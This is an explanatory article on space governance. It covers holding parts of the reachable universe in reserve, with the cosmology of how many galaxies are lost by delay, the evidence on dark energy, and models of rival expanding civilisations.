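# Reserving unallocated portions of the universe for later decision

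## What it means to hold part of the universe in reserve

To hold part of the universe in reserve is to leave it unowned so that people who live later can decide what to do with it. The idea belongs to space governance, the study of the rules under which countries, companies and individuals act beyond Earth. In most proposals, people alive at the start divide a small part of space among owners. This first allocation might cover the solar system, or a few per cent of everything anyone could ever reach. The rest is the reserve. An institution, called the holder, has authority over the reserve until a later decision releases it, all at once or in portions called tranches.

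The literature is recent and thin. Much of it is essays and blog posts that give the idea a paragraph or two, and few work out a design in detail.

### Why anyone would divide galaxies

No spacecraft has come near even the closest star beyond the Sun, so nobody yet needs rules for sharing out galaxies. Self-replicating probes could change this. Such a probe would build copies of itself from material it finds, so one launch could spread to many stars. The theory of self-replicating machines goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, and engineers often call these spacecraft von Neumann probes.

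Self-replicating probes are attractive because the people who start the expedition need to supply only the first generation, and the expedition supplies the rest. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that exploring a galaxy with ships from home would drain the home system. If every probe makes one copy of itself in each round, 37 rounds turn one probe into more than 100 billion (2^37 ≈ 1.4 × 10^11), roughly one for each star in a large galaxy. Travel takes up most of the time, and published estimates for filling the Milky Way range from 4 million to 300 million years.

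No one has built a self-replicating probe. A 1982 NASA study examined a self-replicating lunar factory. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) cites that study and argues that less capable probes would be enough, ones that copy some of their parts, repair themselves and scavenge the rest. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) described the concept as still hypothetical. Earlier reviews had attributed the difficulty mainly to weak computing power and immature artificial intelligence, and AI has improved enormously since then. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), the engineer Alex Ellery already places large self-replicating probes within immediate human capacities. That is optimistic, since nobody has demonstrated a machine that can turn raw rock into a working copy of itself.

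The argument that the question could arise within decades therefore rests on AI. If superintelligent systems, far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, take over research, a century's progress might take ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses this possibility in a chapter on "a century in a decade", and lists space governance among the challenges that would follow. *Space governance*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which people then launch many small, fast probes in one short period, and those probes and their descendants settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. 80,000 Hours reasonably calls this scenario very speculative. But if it happened, the decision would be made at launch, millions of years before the probes arrived.

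If people may take whatever their probes can reach, a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could make that lead permanent, without violence, by grabbing the solar system's unclaimed resources. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The lead could become permanent because the Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight. Farther out, the race itself might waste resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes settlers who burn up stars to push more probes closer to the speed of light, though it leaves open how much anyone could waste this way. An agreement to divide the resources removes the reward for hurrying, and so does an agreement not to divide them, if people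 keep to it.

*contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people have reason to care whether they get one galaxy or a thousand. Additional luxuries soon add little enjoyment, but usable energy sustains life and thought, and the years of both may scale almost in proportion to the resources available. On this view, the owner of a thousand galaxies can live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Someone who wants to create as much happiness as possible has a similar reason to want more.

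Others think the whole discussion is naive. The January 2026 essay *on owning galaxies* mocks the expectation that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for moons and galaxies, and treats the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence intact as a failure of imagination. This is a stronger objection to dividing the universe than to keeping a reserve, because a title to a galaxy is worthless unless somebody upholds it for millions of years, and a reserve has no titles to uphold. But a reserve still needs somebody who can stop others from taking it, and there may be no such body in a world where property has collapsed.

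### How much there is to reserve

The reachable universe is everything that a signal or probe leaving now could ever arrive at. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calls it the affectable universe. It has an edge because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves Earth today will travel forever, but it will take longer to reach each successive group of galaxies, and it will never reach some galaxies at all. The limit is 16.5 billion light-years away, measured in today's distances. Less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe are inside it.

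The number of galaxies follows from the radius. A sphere with a radius of 16,500 million light-years has a volume of (4/3)π × 16,500³, or about 1.9 × 10^13 cubes measuring a million light-years on each side. Ord takes an average of 0.0009 galaxies per cube from a recent survey, which gives about 17 billion galaxies, and rounds up to 20 billion because nobody knows how many faint galaxies the surveys miss. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. In a world of 8 billion people, each person's share would be two and a half galaxies, with at least about 125 billion stars (10^21 ÷ (8 × 10^9)).

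These figures are for something that travels at the speed of light. A craft that keeps up a fraction *f* of that speed can cover only the fraction *f* of the distance, and so *f*³ of the volume:

- at half the speed of light, an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies;
- at a tenth, a thousandth of it, or about 20 million;
- below roughly 0.2%, perhaps no galaxy but the Milky Way, whose gravity a craft starting from Earth could not then escape.

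The size of any reserve depends on how fast spacecraft can travel, which depends on engineering that nobody has done. It is therefore safer to agree on a share, such as "a tenth of whatever proves reachable", than on a fixed number of galaxies. A share works at any travel speed, while an agreement on two billion galaxies might cover more than exist within range.

Ord puts the Sun's output at 4 × 10^26 watts and that of all the stars in the reachable universe at 4 × 10^46. A first allocation of the solar system alone would hand out one part in 10^20 of the starlight and hold back the rest. Its owners would still have about two billion times the 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth intercepts. A reserve seems to require little sacrifice in large part because an amount that is negligible on the cosmic scale would be unimaginable wealth for everyone alive.

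The boundary is also moving inwards, and about three galaxies pass out of reach each year. In the long run, we will be able to reach only the Local Group, which consists of the Milky Way and the 54 other galaxies bound to it by gravity. This assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Modest departures from that would change little. If the acceleration stopped, the limit might vanish, which would remove much of the worry about delay.

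### Ownership, use and arrival

"Leaving a region alone" can mean withholding ownership, the recognised right to keep others out and to sell. It can also mean withholding use, meaning mining, building and collecting starlight, or withholding arrival, so that no craft goes there at all. Suppose that people agree to reserve the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies, which lies about 50 million light-years away and has around 1,000 galaxies.

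People might withhold only the ownership of a cluster. Anyone could send probes there and gather energy, much as anyone may fish on the high seas, but no one could sell a star or exclude others from it. A later generation that wanted to divide the cluster would have only what the users had left, and those users would by then have interests to defend.

They might instead let probes arrive but forbid them to use what they find. One probe would enter each galaxy, turn an asteroid or two into telescopes, workshops and defences, and leave everything else as it was until instructions came. The cluster would then be settled but unowned. If the probes occupy and protect it for owners to be chosen later, the arrangement is settlement in trust. The ban on use can't be complete, because probes need material to repair themselves, so somebody has to decide how many asteroids each probe may use.

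If they also keep probes from arriving, the cluster stays untouched, with no machine there that could depart from its instructions or keep anyone else out. Once people decided who gets the Virgo cluster, the new owners' probes would need another 50 million years to get there at nearly the speed of light, or a little over 500 million at a tenth of that speed.

A region can also be owned before it is settled or used. Someone in Lagos could hold the title to a Virgo galaxy that no probe will reach for 50 million years, and an auction of galaxies would hand out such titles. That galaxy would be untouched but not in reserve, because its ownership would already have been decided. Using a region requires something there to do the work, so a region can be untouched, settled but not in use, or in use. In each condition it may or may not have owners, which makes six combinations. A reserve can be any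 of the three without owners.

Granting ownership, permitting use and launching probes are not equally easy to reverse. A vote can create owners in a day, but nobody can restore fuel that permitted users have burned. A launch may be the hardest to undo, because a replicating probe has descendants and a recall works only if every one of them obeys. A reserve should prevent what is usually called lock-in, a state of affairs that later people can no longer change. Lock-in doesn't require owners. Probes that carry bad instructions to every star in the Virgo cluster could permanently determine the cluster's future even if it still legally belonged to nobody. The reserve would then have lost most of its option value, the extra value of keeping a choice open when one expects to learn something before making it.

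The form of a reserve also affects how its holder might lose it. Where use is free, the more likely danger is encroachment, which is gradual use or occupation without any decision to release the region. Every form is threatened by seizure, which means taking the reserve, or taking control of its holder, by force, by law or by fait accompli. The annual risk of loss is the chance per year that someone seizes the reserve or that its holder fails. Even a small annual risk matters when the plan is to wait for centuries.

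### From the long reflection to staged division

The idea of postponing the largest decisions is older than the idea of a reserve. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, and then work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He called this second period the long reflection. The proposal sets the order of these steps but leaves open who controls the stars during the reflection. A civilisation could spend a thousand years reflecting and meanwhile lose control of the outcome to its own probes.

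In a 2025 essay, MacAskill turned the general advice into possible rules for space. He suggests delaying the start of large-scale extraction or settlement through treaties, the example of leading countries, or norms. The rules could be temporary, or could take effect only once some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. His options include bans on ownership, bans on use, and a clause in new laws that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause could be adopted now without much resistance, because the governments and companies concerned see rapid expansion as extremely unlikely. He presents these ideas as untested and expects many of them to prove misguided. The travel clause would keep the Virgo cluster, for example, untouched, whereas a ban on ownership would leave it open to any user who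 could get there.

Proposals with a timetable appeared in 2026 around the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario its forecasters wrote as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040, and people then have to decide what happens to space. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved the auctions of galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared Washington policymakers would find them too strange. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that tradable claims would let the people who are rich when advanced AI arrives buy up the cosmos for good. It prefers to divide only the nearest 1,000 light-years now, and notes that the *AI 2040* team also floated a release in steps of 10%. Both schedules cover ownership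 but do not settle whether probes may set off for a share of space before it is handed out.

The nightwatchman essay proposes that every probe carry an AI overseer to its destination to enforce a short code of universal rules. It accepts that launches may have to wait until people have thought carefully about what those rules should be. This delay would not depend on who will own the destination.

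Existing law already holds space partly in reserve. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars states from appropriating any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by other means. States dispute what this leaves to private users. The United States provided for private property rights in space in a 2015 law, and Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws to attract space companies. Rainer Zitelmann, in Reason's *Why you can't settle Mars or colonize the Moon without real property* (2026), counts the treaty among the obstacles to settlement. The treaty rules out national ownership but leaves arrival and much use open to whoever gets there first.

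## How many galaxies are lost by waiting

Each year of waiting puts three or four more galaxies out of reach. This loss is the most certain drawback of a reserve, and it follows from the way space expands.

### Why travel has a limit

The space between groups of galaxies expands while a traveller crosses it. To separate this expansion from the traveller's own motion, cosmologists use a fixed map that shows every galaxy at its present distance. They measure the expansion with the scale factor *a*, which is 1 today and will be 2 when the distances between groups have doubled. Light travels one light-year of real space every year. But when *a* is 2, a real light-year is only half a light-year on the map, so light moves half as far towards its destination on the map each year as it does today.

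Expansion puts galaxies permanently out of reach only if it accelerates. If space expanded at a steady rate, each doubling of cosmic distances would take twice as long as the one before. The extra time would make up for light's slower progress across a map that stretches with space, so light would eventually reach every galaxy. Accelerating expansion removes that extra time. In the standard model of cosmology, where dark energy keeps a constant density, cosmic distances eventually double every 12 billion years. Light then covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year period as in the last. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2, light that travels forever never gets farther on the map than twice the distance it covers in the first of these periods.

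That distance is the sum of each future year's progress on the map:

R = c ∫ dt / a(t), from today to the infinite future

Ord uses an expansion rate of one part in 14.4 billion per year, with matter making up 0.308 of the universe's present energy and dark energy 0.692 (radiation is too scarce to matter). Writing *u* for 1/*a* gives an integral that anyone can check with a spreadsheet:

R = 14.4 billion light-years × ∫ du / √(0.308u³ + 0.692), from u = 0 to u = 1

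The expression under the integral equals 1 today and rises to 1.20 in the far future. Its average is 1.145, so R is 14.4 × 1.145, or about 16.5 billion light-years. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, gets 16.6 billion from slightly different measurements. Astronomers can also recognise the boundary by its redshift. Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2018), in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events*, put it at 1.87, which means light from a galaxy there reaches Earth with its waves stretched to 2.87 times their original length.

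A light signal can catch up with a galaxy somewhat more than 14.4 billion light-years away, because the expansion carries the signal along too. People often mistakenly place the limit at 14.4 billion light-years, where galaxies recede at the speed of light.

### The yearly loss

Someone who leaves a year late misses the first year's progress. Since *a* is 1 today, that progress is one light-year, and R shrinks by one light-year per year. Volume goes as the cube of the radius, so the share lost is three times the share of the radius lost:

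3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 ÷ 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. The unrounded fraction gives an average loss of 3.6 galaxies a year out of 20 billion, or 3.2 with Ord's unrounded count of 17.5 billion. The actual losses come in clumps, because a whole cluster crosses the boundary at about the same time.

Slower craft lose the same share of their reachable galaxies for each year of delay. A craft that sustains a fraction *f* of the speed of light reaches a distance of *f* × R, and a year's delay reduces that by *f* light-years, so *f* cancels when the loss is expressed as a share. At a tenth of the speed of light, the loss is one galaxy every 275 years (5.5 billion ÷ the 20 million galaxies within reach). According to Ord, the proportions hold from about 2% of the speed of light upwards. Below that, the result depends on which galaxies are nearby.

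This assumes that the craft keeps re-accelerating. Expansion slows a coasting craft, which greatly reduces its total reach. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a craft launched at half the speed of light gets 4.0 billion light-years if it coasts and 7.7 billion if it constantly restores its speed. However, the share of galaxies lost per year of delay hardly changes. A slow coasting craft launched at a fraction *f* of the speed of light can cover about 8*f* billion light-years. If it leaves a year late, it misses *f* light-years of travel but recovers 8/14.4 of that, because expansion has had a year less to slow it. The share lost is 3 × (1 − 8/14.4) ÷ 8 billion, or about one part in 6 billion.

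| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000018% | 360 |
| 1,000 years | 0.000018% | 3,600 |
| 1 million years | 0.018% | 3.6 million |
| 100 million years | 1.8% | 360 million |
| 1 billion years | 16.6% | 3.3 billion |

The figures in the first three rows are the delay divided by 5.5 billion years. This shortcut still works at 100 million years, where it differs from the full integral only in the second decimal place. At a billion years it gives 18.2% instead of 16.6%, and at 10 billion it gives an impossible 182% instead of 83%. The shortcut fails because the sphere shrinks, so each layer it sheds contains fewer galaxies than the last, and because a light-year of real space covers less and less of the map. Ord's own table has the last two rows in round figures, as 2% and 20%.

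The galaxies lost this way are all in the outermost layer of the reachable universe. The Virgo cluster, 50 million light-years away, will stay within reach of light until space has grown about 350-fold, which takes 8.4 doublings, or about 100 billion years. The 350-fold figure is 17.3 billion light-years, the distance light could cover if space were already doubling every 12 billion years, divided by the distance to the cluster. People who reserved only nearby clusters could deliberate for longer than the present age of the universe without losing any of them.

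The galaxies at the edge are also the last that anyone would reach. By Ord's figures, a craft leaving now at a constant speed would pass 99% of its reachable galaxies within 100 billion years. A delay of 50 million years would put only galaxies from the final 1% out of reach. Light leaving today would need almost 290 billion years to get to the galaxies lost by a delay of a thousand years. Those galaxies would still be worth something by then, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, but nobody alive at the first allocation could expect to use them early.

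### Why published counts differ

Some sources say that 4 billion galaxies are within reach, not 20 billion. The smaller number comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013). *Eternity in six hours* works out how a civilisation might use a few hours of the Sun's output to launch probes at every reachable galaxy, and finds that probes launched at 99% of the speed of light could reach 4.13 billion galaxies.

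Part of the gap comes from distance. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast after launch and reach 13.3 billion light-years, and the older cosmological measurements they used put even the limit for light at 15.4 billion. Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light-years gives 1.9 times the volume that their probes reach. The rest of the gap comes from what counts as a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright ones, about 0.013 per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). Ord's density is 0.0009 per cubic million light-years, or 0.031 per cubic megaparsec, which is 2.4 times as many. Together the two differences raise the count from 4.13 billion to about 19 billion (4.13 × 1.9 × 2.4).

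The estimates differ much more at lower speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg find 116 million galaxies within reach at half the speed of light, where Ord's rule gives 2.5 billion. Most of the gap arises because coasting probes lose speed. In Sandberg's later calculation, stopping once every billion years to get back up to speed extends the range by 86%, which multiplies the volume by more than six (1.86³ ≈ 6.4). Waiting a million years to design a better probe would lose very few galaxies by comparison.

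### Does the share matter, or the number?

In *The Precipice*, Ord argues against a desperate rush to reach other galaxies, though he grants that losing whole galaxies every year might seem to call for one. He thinks the relative loss is what matters, and one part in 5 billion is very little. In the later paper, he says a year's delay could make up for this loss by improving any one of three things by one part in 5 billion: the speed of spacecraft, the chance that civilisation survives until launch, or what people eventually do in each galaxy.

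The improvement in speed needed to make up for a delay is even smaller, because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the speed. A thousand-year delay reduces the radius within reach by 1,000 ÷ 16.5 billion, or six parts in 100 million. A craft designed for half the speed of light would make this up by going 9 metres per second faster. Sandberg asks instead when a later but faster craft would overtake an earlier one, and gets a similar answer. Over a billion light-years, at speeds close to that of light, an improvement of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait.

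*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a very different impression. It supposes that a computer built around each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way, could perform 10^42 operations per second. If a human mind needs 10^17 operations per second, the stars could support 10^38 minds at once, so a century's delay forgoes roughly 10^38 lives. If only biological people count, at 10 billion per star, the loss is still more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

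This loss comes from nearby stars that shine unused. The loss of receding galaxies is separate, but it can be counted the same way. If the reachable universe has at least 10^21 stars, a year's delay loses at least 1.8 × 10^11 of them (10^21 ÷ 5.5 billion), or nearly 6,000 every second. At 10 billion people per star, that is room for 1.8 × 10^21 people, more than 200 billion times the number alive now. A loss that large is hard to call negligible just because even more remains.

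Bostrom still considers reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, more important than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a small change in the chance of ever settling them matters more than any delay people could realistically cause. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth more than 10 million years of delay. If the only loss counted is galaxies receding out of reach, the same cut would make up for about 55 million years of delay (1% of 5.5 billion).

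So Ord and Bostrom largely agree about what to do, even though Ord reports the loss as a tiny share and Bostrom as a huge number. For a reserve, the share is usually the right measure, because the gain from deciding well also grows with the number of galaxies. A thousand years of deliberation would make up for the loss of 3,600 galaxies if it improved the use of the others by one part in 5.5 million. The number is the right measure when the delay brings no such improvement or only a benefit of fixed size. Postponing a launch to spare some officials an awkward negotiation, for example, would waste room for an immense number of lives.

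Someone who doesn't think that merely possible people can lose out will not be persuaded by Bostrom's totals. Bostrom points out that such a person may still want to move quickly, so that people now alive survive to enjoy the results. This is a good reason to hurry with medicine and perhaps with the solar system, but a weak one for hurrying to claim galaxies that nobody could reach for 100 billion years.

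### Collecting stars before they recede

An advanced civilisation may be able to keep some stars from receding. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that it send craft to other galaxies, enclose their stars in energy collectors, and use the stars' own output to propel them to the Local Group. The Local Group's gravity would then hold them against further expansion.

The speed that a star can reach this way follows from its energy output. A star of mass *M* and luminosity *L* that puts a fraction η of its output into motion for a time Δt reaches

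v = √(2ηLΔt ÷ M)

For the Sun, with η = 1, this is 1.2% of the speed of light after a billion years. Mirrors that only reflect the starlight in one direction would give it less than a hundredth of that speed, so the civilisation would have to expel part of the star as propellant. Hooper does not specify how. Stars much heavier than the Sun burn out on the way, and stars below about a fifth of its mass emit too little power to overcome the expansion of the universe. Between those masses, a civilisation that started now and travelled at up to 10% of the speed of light could gather stars from about 160 million light-years away. With a top speed of 1%, the range would be about 65 million light-years, which still includes the Virgo cluster.

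Hooper estimates that 30 billion years from now the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that efficiency is nearly perfect and that the stars are at the start of their lives when the craft arrive.

Star collection does very little to reduce the yearly loss. A sphere with a radius of 160 million light-years holds about a millionth of the reachable volume ((160 ÷ 16,500)³ ≈ 10⁻⁶), and the galaxies people lose by waiting are about a hundred times farther away. Star collection could help a holder keep a nearby reserve together for longer than 100 billion years. But the holder would have to send machines to every star and use much of its light to move it, so the reserve would not stay untouched or unused.

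### If dark energy is weakening

Recent measurements give some reason to doubt that dark energy has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its density. A constant density means *w* = −1. Ord explains that the travel limit still holds for any *w* between −1 and −1/3, but above −1/3 travellers could eventually reach any galaxy. If *w* stayed below −1, expansion would one day tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

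The doubt comes mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies and uses a regular pattern in their spacing to measure past expansion. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) found that dark energy that changes over time fits the data better than constant dark energy. The preference was only 1.7σ from the galaxy map alone, and 3.1σ with the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. Adding distances measured from exploding stars gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue, according to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026).

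The strongest of these results has since weakened. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that corrections to the supernova data lowered it from 4.2σ to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3.2σ mismatch about once in 700 tries. Physicists normally wait for 5σ, or about one in 2 million, before announcing a discovery. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regrouped DESI's galaxies and found the same range. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) reports that the preference for changing dark energy is now below 3σ with two of the three main supernova catalogues.

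Sceptics can also argue that the evidence is narrow. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w0wa Tension* (2026) traces the galaxy map's support for changing dark energy to a single group of galaxies, and finds that supernovae by themselves add very little. But when Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether misjudged measurement errors could have created the signal, in *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, it survived at about 3σ to 4σ. Changing dark energy is therefore a serious possibility but not an established fact. The acceleration itself looks more certain. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) answers a 2025 claim, by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul, that the acceleration had already stopped.

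*Supernovae Unite* (2026) gives the tightest measurement so far, merging two supernova catalogues and combining them with the other data. Using the common formula *w* = w₀ + wₐ(1 − *a*), it finds w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60, so *w* is −0.861 today and rising. On these numbers, *w* passes −1/3 when 0.60 × (*a* − 1) = 0.861 − 0.333. That is when space is 1.9 times its present scale, about 11 billion years from now. After that, under the formula, dark energy fades away and the travel limit disappears. But cosmologists chose the formula because it conveniently summarises the past, and it may be a poor guide to the next 11 billion years.

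If the limit did vanish, waiting would not put any galaxies out of reach. People who left later would arrive later, and the remaining downsides would be that unused stars burn in the meantime and that another civilisation might get there first. However, Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions the remote possibility that fading dark energy could lead to a Big Crunch, in which expansion reverses and the universe collapses. Everything in the universe, including any reserve, would then have to be used before the collapse.

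Smaller departures from a constant density hardly change the yearly loss. If *w* stayed at −0.9, the 0.692 in the integral would become 0.692u^0.3, the limit would move out to 19.4 billion light-years, and the yearly loss would fall to one part in 6.5 billion. If *w* stayed at −1.1, the limit would be 14.3 billion light-years and the loss one part in 4.8 billion. In both cases the limit now shrinks by one light-year per year, because *a* is 1 today whatever dark energy does later, so the share lost depends only on R. For a year's delay to lose even one part in a million, R would have to be 3 million light-years, not much farther than the Andromeda galaxy.

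## What else is lost or gained while stars stand unused

Expansion takes galaxies out of reach, but the galaxies that stay within reach change too. Their stars burn fuel without anyone using the energy. The space around them cools, which some researchers see as a reason to wait. And if other civilisations exist, one of them may reach these galaxies first.

### How fast stars use themselves up

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Energy has mass (E = mc²), so the light carries mass away:

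3.8 × 10^26 watts × 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ÷ (3 × 10^8 metres per second)² ≈ 1.3 × 10^17 kilograms a year

The Sun's mass is 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so it loses about 7 parts in 10^14 of its mass each year. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gets the same rate from the 0.068% of its mass that the Sun turns into radiation over its 10-billion-year life.

The loss is much larger as a share of the Sun's fuel. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns only 0.7% of its mass into energy, so the Sun has to fuse about 143 kilograms of hydrogen to radiate one kilogram (1 ÷ 0.007). Hydrogen makes up roughly 70% of the Sun, so the share of hydrogen used is about 200 times the share of mass lost (143 ÷ 0.7). The Sun therefore uses about one part in 70 billion of its hydrogen each year (1.4 parts in 10^11).

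A civilisation that can get energy only from fusion should use the hydrogen figure, because helium is of little use to it. One that can convert matter to energy more fully, perhaps by dropping it into a spinning black hole, should use the mass figure. A kilogram of helium is about as useful to it as a kilogram of hydrogen, so it loses only the energy that stars have already radiated away.

Both figures assume that people can use all of a star's material. The Sun will fuse only about a tenth of its mass (0.068% ÷ 0.7%), because most of its hydrogen never reaches the core. Someone who only collected the Sun's light would lose one part in 10 billion of its lifetime supply with each year of delay, or one part in 5 billion of what is left, since the Sun is about halfway through its life.

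The expansion of the universe puts one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year. That is about 2,700 times the fraction of its mass that the Sun loses in a year and 13 times the fraction of its hydrogen, but almost the same as the fraction lost to someone who can only collect sunlight. Most stars are smaller than the Sun and burn for much longer, so someone collecting light from another star would usually lose a smaller fraction each year.

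The Sun radiates away its mass at a fairly typical rate. Ord's figure for all the starlight in the reachable universe, 4 × 10^46 watts, is equivalent to a mass loss of 1.4 × 10^37 kilograms a year. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that the stars within 13.3 billion light-years have a total mass of 1.9 × 10^50 kilograms, which scales up to 3.6 × 10^50 within Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light-years. Dividing the annual loss by this larger mass gives 4 parts in 10^14 a year, a little over half the Sun's rate.

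Bostrom's count of forgone lives is based on this unused light. A century of sunlight could support a great many people, but it is only one part in 100 million of what the Sun will emit over its life. The rest could still support people later, and a civilisation that could also use the helium would have lost less than one part in 100 billion.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggested that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations may have settled large regions long ago and then gone dormant until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot season. If their reasoning holds, the contents of a reserve become more valuable with time.

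The argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must give up as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Today's background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), so one joule is enough for at most 4 × 10^22 erasures. At half the temperature, it would be enough for twice as many. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, in steps that it can run backwards. But it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory for reuse.

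The background temperature halves every time cosmic distances double. It will stop falling at about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, because accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation of its own. That is 10^30 times colder than today, so a joule could then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. Getting there takes about 100 halvings, or 1.2 trillion years at 12 billion years each (Sandberg and colleagues give 1.4 trillion). Turning only the Earth's mass into energy at that point would allow about 100 times as much computing as using up the whole observable universe today.

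The same paper shows that the full factor is out of reach in practice. A computer heats itself, and even a civilisation the size of a supercluster that used a single watt would be at 2.8 × 10^-11 kelvin, far above the minimum. Below about 10^-8 kelvin, quantum effects cause more errors than heat does, so further cooling helps little. A more realistic design would run at that temperature for more than 10^44 years, on the output of one large power station. The gain over computing today would be a factor of about 270 million (2.7 ÷ 10^-8), still far larger than any loss from delay considered so far.

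Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's limit but reject an assumption behind the argument, that a computer has to dump its waste heat into the background radiation. On their account, computing uses up disequilibrium, the differences between things that have not yet settled to a common state. Suppose a civilisation has one hot body and one cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can power a device that moves disorder out of the computer's memory and into the cold body. This works until the two bodies reach the same temperature. The number of bits the civilisation can erase is

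(S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

where *S* is the entropy, or disorder, of the two bodies at the start and *S*_max is their entropy once they have evened out. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so doing the same work a trillion years later gains nothing. The universe today is full of hot stars and cold gas, and a civilisation could exploit those differences now without giving up any later bonus.

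Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach, so that nothing leaks heat against its wishes, and has used up all the differences within that matter. All that remains is the temperature difference between its lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. The number of erasures this allows is proportional to *x* − 1 − ln *x*, where *x* is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the sky. For matter at 300 kelvin, the expression equals 105 today and 293 when the sky has cooled to 1 kelvin, about 16 billion years from now. Waiting until then would nearly triple the number of erasures in this last stage. Even this gain is doubtful, because the civilisation could enclose some of the background radiation in a container and use it as another cold body, as Bennett and colleagues point out.

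The reply appears sound. Sandberg confirmed that it summarises the original argument fairly, though Bennett and colleagues caution that the original authors do not necessarily endorse their model of it. Both sides assume that the background radiation is an infinite heat sink, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model could undermine either conclusion. The reply still leaves a possible bonus at the very end of a civilisation's life, after it has used up its stars.

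A holder therefore can't count the cooling of the universe as a benefit of waiting. If anything, the reply gives a reason to take control early, because an unmanaged star radiates its heat into the cold sky and wastes a temperature difference that somebody could have used. The original hypothesis doesn't support an untouched reserve either. Its civilisations must expand before they sleep, because even the Virgo cluster will be out of reach after about 100 billion years.

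### What rival civilisations could take

Most models of expanding civilisations assume that civilisations appear at random places and times, that each spreads outwards as a sphere at a steady speed, and that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If *m* is the average number of civilisations whose spheres would cover a typical point by a given date, the share of space still free is e^−m. That is 37% when *m* is 1 and 5% when *m* is 3. The physicist S. Jay Olson has used this formula in a series of papers, and *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies a simplified version of it to individual galaxies.

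Nobody has observed an expanding civilisation, so modellers have to estimate *m* from humanity's own situation. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it can build a civilisation. With *n* such steps, the chance of having passed them all grows as time to the power *n*. The paper takes *n* = 6 as a middle estimate, which makes late arrivals far more likely than early ones. Since many stars will shine for trillions of years, humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. The paper's explanation is that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe, which sets a deadline for new ones because they can't arise in space that is already taken.

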